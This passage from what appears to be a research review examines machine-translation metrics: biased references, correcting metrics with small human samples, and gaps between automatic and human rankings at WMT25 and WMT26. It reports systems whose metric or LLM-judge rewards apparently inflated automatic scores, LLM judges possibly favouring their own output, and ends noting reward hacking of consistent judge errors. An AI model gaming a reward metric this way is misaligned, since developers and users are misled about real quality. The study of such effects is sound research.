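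The comparison between model sizes is more worrying. Both metrics put the 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma ahead of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the report presents this as a gain in efficiency. But human raters gave the smaller model a larger penalty in seven of the ten language pairs. For English–Serbian, its penalty was 15.8, compared with 10.4 for the larger model.

Interference probably explains part of the disagreement, since only one of the two models was trained on MetricX scores. But the human ratings used different texts, and three of the ten language pairs did not have English as the source, so some of the disagreement may come from the test material.

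### When the reference is worse than the translation

Reference-based metrics can also fail as a check because the reference itself is wrong. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined WMT's MQM ratings from 2022 to 2024, in which annotators rated the references alongside the systems. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs, but in 2024 none did. The reference came second for Japanese–Chinese and eighth for English–Spanish, and the two English–German references came sixth and ninth. Annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair and year.

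A further test measured how metrics respond to bad references. Each translation stayed fixed while its reference was damaged in one of seven ways, and the test counted how often the score went up. It covered translation from English into German, Chinese and Korean, with 705 segments per language.

| Damage to the reference | chrF | xCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0% | 2% | 1% |
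| Negation added or removed | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Replaced by a translation in a third language | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| Names replaced by other names | 98% | 27% | 23% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects a changed name, but their chrF result is suspicious. Changing a name in the reference should slightly reduce its overlap with a correct translation, but chrF rose by 43 points on average. The rise was largest, at 49 points, when the fewest names had changed. We would expect this if the altered references had been based on the translation being scored instead of the original reference. If so, the results for xCOMET and MetricX are also doubtful, as is the finding that changed names reversed the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems.

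The results for references in a third language are easier to accept because they agree with what Zouhar and colleagues found for COMET-22. MetricX-24's score worsened by only 0.8 points on average when the reference was in another language, compared with 7.1 when it was an unrelated sentence in the right language. The small change isn't necessarily a fault, because the translation was the same. But a metric whose score depends so little on the reference's language is unlikely to detect output in the wrong language.

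Kim and colleagues also looked at naturally occurring errors by scoring one English–German reference against the other. They report that chrF's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.14 to −0.16 when the reference used for comparison contained errors. The 0.14 comes from only 73 segments, so the true correlation could easily be zero. It is also unclear how they calculated these correlations, since they kept only segments where the translation being scored had no errors, and those should all have the same MQM score.

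Combining scores with and without a reference did not solve the problem with names. The average of the two rises whenever the reference-based score does, because damage to the reference doesn't affect the QE score. Taking the lower of the two reduced xCOMET's failures on changed names from 38% to 21% at the mildest level of damage, but mostly by ignoring the reference.

### Correcting a metric with a small human sample

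Human ratings are the most direct independent check, but they are expensive. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show how to combine a few human ratings with automatic scores, using a statistical method called prediction-powered inference.

To compare two systems, a developer has people rate both systems' translations of L randomly chosen segments, and runs the metric on those and on U further segments. Let d be the difference between the systems in human scores on a segment, and f the difference in metric scores. The estimate of the true difference in quality, slightly rearranged from the paper, is

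δ̂ = d̄_L + λ · ( f̄_U − f̄_L )

where d̄_L and f̄_L are averages over the rated segments and f̄_U is the average over the others.

Suppose that people rate 100 segments and find system A better by 0.5 points. The metric puts A ahead by 3.4 points on those segments and by 3.0 on 900 others. The rated sample therefore seems to favour A slightly more than the rest of the test set does, and with λ = 0.3 the estimate becomes 0.5 + 0.3 · (3.0 − 3.4) = 0.38. If training had inflated A's metric score by another 10 points on every segment, both metric leads would grow by 10 and the estimate would stay at 0.38.

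More irregular errors also cancel on average, because the rated segments are a random sample and should contain them as often as the others do. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the metric is. The best λ is

λ* = Cov(d, f) / ( (1 + L/U) · Var(f) )

which is large when the metric's differences follow the human ones closely and zero when they are unrelated. In practice, the developer estimates it from the rated sample.

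Gao and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly drawing small samples from WMT data that people had rated in full. When they used only GEMBA, a language-model judge, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Intervals from the combined method contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

The metric saves a modest share of the human ratings. When U is much larger than L, that share is approximately the squared correlation between d and f, so a correlation of 0.35 saves about 12%. For Czech–Ukrainian in 2024, the reference-based MetricX-24 would have saved 12.4% of the ratings, its QE version 4.4% and CometKiwi 2.5%. The best metric for English–German in 2022 would have saved 15.5%. Having people rate both systems on the same source segments often matters more. Using separate segments for each system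 raised the variance of the combined estimate by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

In simulations with only 20 rated segments, the standard significance test found a difference between equally good systems up to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of the differences to see how large a gap chance can produce, kept that false-positive rate close to 5%.

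Gao and colleagues did not specifically study systems that had been optimised for the metric. Interference would probably weaken the correlation between differences in metric scores and differences in human ratings, so using the metric would save even fewer human ratings. But λ would also shrink, moving the estimate towards the average of the human ratings alone.

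## Automatic and human rankings at WMT25 and WMT26

WMT holds a general translation competition every year, in which research groups and companies translate the same unseen texts. In 2025 the organisers ranked the systems twice, first with automatic metrics and then with human ratings. Many competitors had used such metrics in training or to choose their output, so comparing the two rankings can show whether the metrics overrated those systems.

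*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Teams submitted 36 of them, and the organisers collected the other 24 from language models and online translation services. Eleven teams reported using MBR decoding, and nine reported using QE on their finished translations.

### Five scores in one ranking

For most language pairs, the automatic ranking, called AutoRank, combined five scores. Two came from GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, which each used the GEMBA-ESA prompt to mark errors and give a score out of 100 without a reference. The other three came from MetricX-24 and xCOMET, which used a reference, and CometKiwi, which did not.

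The organisers averaged each metric's scores over the test set and rescaled each system's average x as

z = (x − median) / (Q₁₀₀ − Q₂₅)

where Q₁₀₀ is the best system's average and a quarter of the systems fall below Q₂₅. Suppose the best system has 86 on some metric, the median is 80 and Q₂₅ is 76. The best system then gets 0.6, and a system with 84 gets 0.4. A broken system with 20 gets −6 but does not change the others' values. Dividing by the full range from worst to best would have reduced the gap between the top two from 0.2 to 0.03, and this metric would have had little influence on the ranking.

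AutoRank then averages the five z values with equal weight and rescales the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems. An AutoRank is therefore a scaled score rather than a position in the ranking. For English–Chinese, the best system had 1.0 and the next two had 4.0.

The organisers changed the method for some language pairs. Where there were no references, as for English–Italian, they dropped CometKiwi and ran MetricX-24 and xCOMET without a reference. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, they used only chrF++, because nobody had shown that the other metrics work for these languages.

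AutoRank also determined which systems people would rate. For each language pair, the organisers chose the eight highest-ranked systems in the "constrained" category, for openly released models of at most 20 billion parameters. They then added the highest-ranked remaining systems to reach a total of about 18. A system that was not selected kept its automatic rank as its official result, so teams had a reason to seek high metric scores for their own sake.

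The organisers published the automatic results first, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). They warned that these results "may exhibit a bias toward systems that employ re-ranking techniques", such as QE or MBR decoding, and said that the human ranking would replace them.

### Two rankings of the same systems

People rated translations in 16 language pairs, on the half of the test data where the systems' translations differed most. Neighbouring systems often did not differ significantly, so the organisers gave each one a range of ranks. The ranking also included the human references.

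Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters built on Tencent's Hunyuan model, ranked first in the automatic evaluation in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest system in the human evaluation, where it was in the winning group in 14 of the 16 pairs.

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT: AutoRank | Human rank | Human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro: AutoRank | Human rank | Human score |
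|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Korean (MQM) | 1.0 | 1–3 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1–3 | −2.7 |
| English–Italian | 1.0 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 4.4 | 1–4 | 79.4 |
| English–Czech | 1.0 | 2 | 87.1 | 3.4 | 1 | 88.7 |
| English–Chinese | 1.0 | 2–4 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 6–11 | 83.8 |
| English–Estonian | 1.0 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 2.5 | 2 | 78.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 1.0 | 5 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 1.0 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 2–4 | 85.8 |
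| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 4 | 60.6 |
| English–Maasai | 1.0 | 6 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 1 | 9.8 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 11.5 | 19 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1 | 94.9 |

In the human evaluation, Shy-hunyuan-MT's range of ranks began at fifth place or better in 12 of the 16 language pairs, and people rated it above Gemini for English–Chinese. It was also the best constrained system overall, winning that category in 10 pairs. Kocmi and colleagues summarise its human results as considerably lower than those of the top systems, which is fair for Icelandic, Japanese and Egyptian Arabic but understates how well it did overall.

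A re-annotation of English–Serbian translations supports this. One researcher marked both errors and unusually idiomatic passages in 40 documents from nine of the translations. When both were counted, the best three were Gemini, Shy-hunyuan-MT and the human translation. Of 15 error-free segments, 7 came from Gemini, 5 from Shy-hunyuan-MT and 3 from the human translators.

### Whether training on metrics caused the gap

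The organisers suggest that the gap may come from how the system was trained. They say its developers used GRPO with rewards from xCOMET-XXL and GEMBA, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, but their summary table of submissions lists supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning instead. The table lists neither MBR decoding nor QE selection for this system, so the warning about reranking would not have applied to it.

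If that account is right, three of AutoRank's five scores came from metrics closely related to the rewards: a smaller xCOMET model and two judges that used the same family of prompts. CometKiwi and MetricX-24 were trained on many of the same human ratings as xCOMET, so they may also have overrated the system. The organisers had included GEMBA-ESA partly to offset the bias towards reranked systems, but they note that some participants had used it directly as a reward.

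Cohere's two entries allow a more controlled comparison. Command A took part as an ordinary language model, and CommandA-WMT was the same model with preference tuning and MBR decoding. The table shows the seven language pairs in which people rated both entries and AutoRank used learned metrics.

| Language pair | AutoRank: Command A → CommandA-WMT | Human score: Command A → CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|
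| English–Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | 6.0 → 2.9 | −4.7 → −4.3 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in all seven pairs and the human score improved in five, so the changes brought real gains. But AutoRank overstated them. For English–Italian, it placed CommandA-WMT well ahead of Gemini, but human raters scored Gemini almost 4 points higher. For Czech–German, it placed CommandA-WMT ahead of Gemini and GPT-4.1, but human raters ranked CommandA-WMT eighth. Command A was one of AutoRank's judges, which may have helped both versions.

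The large drop for Egyptian Arabic probably has a different cause. Systems tended to translate into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Raters scored many systems close to zero, including Shy-hunyuan-MT (3.2) and a commercial online service. Training on metrics could still have contributed, because optimising a metric that does not penalise the formal language does not push a system towards dialect.

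For Maasai, AutoRank consisted only of chrF++, so the rewards cannot have inflated the automatic score directly. Shy-hunyuan-MT still ranked first, while human annotators ranked it sixth. The human ranking is unreliable, however, because even the professional translation scored below 10 out of 100 and different annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.17.

The test material may also have made the metrics less reliable. The texts were difficult and much longer than the sentences CometKiwi was trained on. For the speech texts, raters watched the original video, but the systems received an automatic transcript. If a system faithfully translates a transcription error, a metric that compares the translation with the transcript can score it highly, even though a rater who heard the speaker might consider it wrong.

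These problems affected every system, so they explain poor agreement in general better than they explain one system's lead. They could favour a small model if metrics missed its typical mistakes. However, IRB-MT, which prompted a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model without training it, had no such advantage for Czech–Ukrainian. Of the 19 entries that people rated, it had the worst AutoRank but came between 15th and 17th in the human ranking.

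The metrics also misranked systems that the organisers had simply prompted, so optimisation by a competition team can't explain these errors. For English–Russian, DeepSeek-V3 had a better AutoRank than Claude 4 (5.7 against 8.7, where lower is better), but people put Claude in places 3 to 5 and DeepSeek in places 6 to 9.

Luck is also unlikely to explain Shy-hunyuan-MT's drop in the human ranking. The winner of any noisy ranking tends to drop in a more accurate one because part of its lead is chance, but chance would have put different systems first in different languages. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all 14 of the human-rated language pairs where AutoRank used learned metrics. Something about its output consistently raised its scores, and the rewards are the most obvious candidate.

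The five scores may not all share a single fault. For each metric, the organisers sorted the translations of each paragraph into ten groups by score. In 24% of cases, a translation's highest and lowest groups were at least six apart. The organisers also tested whether CometKiwi rewards untranslated text. Copies of the source averaged 0.23, compared with 0.55 for the references, so copying would not have helped a system there.

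A gap between automatic and human rankings cannot prove what caused it. A direct test would be to train the Hunyuan model with and without the metric rewards and have people rate both versions. The evidence from CommandA-WMT comes closer to such a test than the evidence from Shy-hunyuan-MT, but it doesn't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of MBR decoding.

### How the competition changed in 2026

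For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate every system except obviously broken ones, so that automatic metrics would no longer decide which systems reached the human evaluation. It also planned not to release preliminary automatic results. Raters would compare translations side by side, as in Zouhar and colleagues' contrastive scheme, and the organisers would choose adaptively which translations to rate. Machine Translate's conference programme lists the organisers' October 2026 findings with a subtitle that matches this plan, "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

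WMT26 had no official automatic ranking, so it has no direct counterpart to Shy-hunyuan-MT's two results. The nearest substitute is how well the metrics ranked the 2026 systems. According to the official figures that *Hy-MT3* reproduces for eight translation directions, system-level agreement with human raters was 0.890 for chrF and 0.885 for spBLEU. These lexical metrics again ranked systems better than COMET-22, xCOMET and CometKiwi, although developers have often used xCOMET and CometKiwi as rewards.

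We would expect this if developers were still optimising learned metrics, but the 2026 task could also explain it. Systems had to follow instructions, such as to use a glossary or a formal tone, and failing to do so counted as an error. xCOMET and CometKiwi do not take such instructions as input. The figures also don't show whether any single system gained as much from the metrics as Shy-hunyuan-MT apparently did.

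### Selecting by pairwise votes

Some competitors in 2026 had replaced small QE models with language-model judges. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam entry that involved no training. Gemini-3.5-Flash and GPT-5.4 each translated a text eight times, and each attempt after the first was a revision of the one before. Gemini-3.5-Flash then compared the candidates in pairs.

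Language models often favour whichever translation comes first in the prompt, so the judge saw each pair in both orders. Let S[i, j] be 1 if candidate i wins when it comes first, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. A candidate's score is

score(i) = Σⱼ S[i, j] − Σⱼ S[j, i]

If the judge picks the first translation both times, the two terms cancel. If candidate i wins in both orders, it gains 2 points. A final round then compared the winners from the two translation models, bringing the total to 142 judgements per text.

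Wu and colleagues used the human ratings from WMT25 to choose the judge. For each source text, they drew eight translations by different systems and compared each evaluator's ranking with the human ranking. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so guessing gives about 0. Guessing would pick the best of eight translations 12.5% of the time.

| Evaluator | Chinese: τ | Chinese: found the best | Russian: τ | Russian: found the best |
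|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash, in pairs | 0.224 | 20.2% | 0.306 | 36.0% |
| MetricX-24 XXL | 0.023 | 18.2% | 0.064 | 17.5% |
| CometKiwi-XL (2023) | 0.016 | 15.7% | 0.049 | 16.0% |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.016 | 15.2% | 0.022 | 11.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that traditional metrics completely fail at this task, and the figures support that conclusion for ordering translations. CometKiwi-XL, which was part of AutoRank, was barely better than guessing. Some of the translations came from systems that had optimised such metrics, which may have made the test harder for the metrics.

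The judge's advantage in finding the best translation is less certain. For Chinese, the difference between 20.2% and 18.2% is four texts out of 198. The human ratings were also noisy. At WMT25, different annotators' scores correlated at 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.36 for English–Russian, so even a perfect evaluator could not have matched them closely.

The evidence for repeated revision is weaker because it depends on the kind of metric that Wu and colleagues reject. The revision experiment used CometKiwi-XL to select among the candidates, and COMET and MetricX-24 to measure the improvement. In the final submission, Gemini-3.5-Flash also selected between its own best translation and GPT-5.4's, so a bias towards its own style could have affected the result.

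### Training with a language-model judge

Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report in *North Small Translate* that Cohere used language-model judges at almost every stage of training its 2026 model. Tom Kocmi also leads the WMT organisers, which the paper discloses as a conflict of interest. The team's WMT26 entry did not use MBR decoding or other selection methods.

The researchers chose the judges after testing evaluators on 24,000 translations that Cohere's annotators had rated. A GEMBA-ESA prompt that scores fluency and accuracy separately agreed with the annotators on 51.0% of comparisons, xCOMET-XL on 44.9% and spBLEU on 43.7%.

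Training on preference pairs brought one of the largest improvements. The current model wrote a draft, a judge marked the errors and a third model corrected them. Marking and correction were repeated until no major error remained, up to ten times. The model was then trained to prefer the corrected version to the draft. The two versions should differ mainly where the draft was wrong, so the model learns less unrelated style from them than from independent translations by two systems, though it can still pick up the correcting model's style.

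After this came reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward, and then a short second round of preference training. These are the average GEMBA-ESA scores on the WMT25 texts for 14 languages:

| Training step | Score |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 71.3 |
| Fine-tuning on translation | 76.2 |
| Preference training | 80.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.0 |
| Second preference training | 81.8 |

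Reinforcement learning improved accuracy but made translation into a few low-resource languages worse, which Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages. The second round of preference training was meant to repair the damage. Even with a stronger evaluator, training still did harm where the reward was least reliable.

The final evaluation also used a GEMBA-ESA prompt, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. On the WMT26 texts, North Small Translate scored 83.6 and Command A+, Cohere's general model on the same foundation, scored 76.5. On an older test set, North Small Translate was slightly behind, with 80.6 to Command A+'s 81.0 on xCOMET-XL. Cohere's researchers consider the older texts too easy to separate strong systems. In their own human evaluation, another strong system made a major error in 15.8% of the 2024 segments and 24.0% of the 2026 ones. This difference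 in difficulty may explain why the specialised model led only on the newer texts, but training and testing with similar judge prompts could produce the same pattern.

### Judges that rate their own translations

*Hy-MT3*, from November 2026, describes Tencent's latest translation models. It does not name a training reward, although the team's 2025 model used GRPO with a language model that scored several aspects of quality. The main evaluator is now TransRubric, which averages the scores of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5. The team built it to measure progress and "to guide model development", so it may have influenced Hy-MT3 even if it was never used as a reward.

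The report also scores every system with a second evaluator, GEMBA, using an OpenAI model as the judge. The largest Hy-MT3 ranked first on average under both TransRubric and GEMBA among models that answer without a reasoning step. On the WMT26 texts, however, it scored 4 points higher than Index-Translate-35B, a competing translation model, under TransRubric but half a point lower under GEMBA.

The judges also disagree about DeepSeek's own translations. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest TransRubric average of all the systems, 94.1, almost 2 points ahead of the next, but it ranked fourth with GEMBA. DeepSeek may have scored its own translations too high in TransRubric, or the OpenAI model may have scored them too low in GEMBA.

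The Tencent team also ran TransRubric repeatedly on the translations that its ten annotators had scored. TransRubric's scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, about a fifth of the standard deviation among the annotators. It agreed with expert-revised scores on which of two translations was better 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators did. Its consistency makes it convenient for development but does not protect against reward hacking, because a model in training can exploit a consistent error more easily than a random one.
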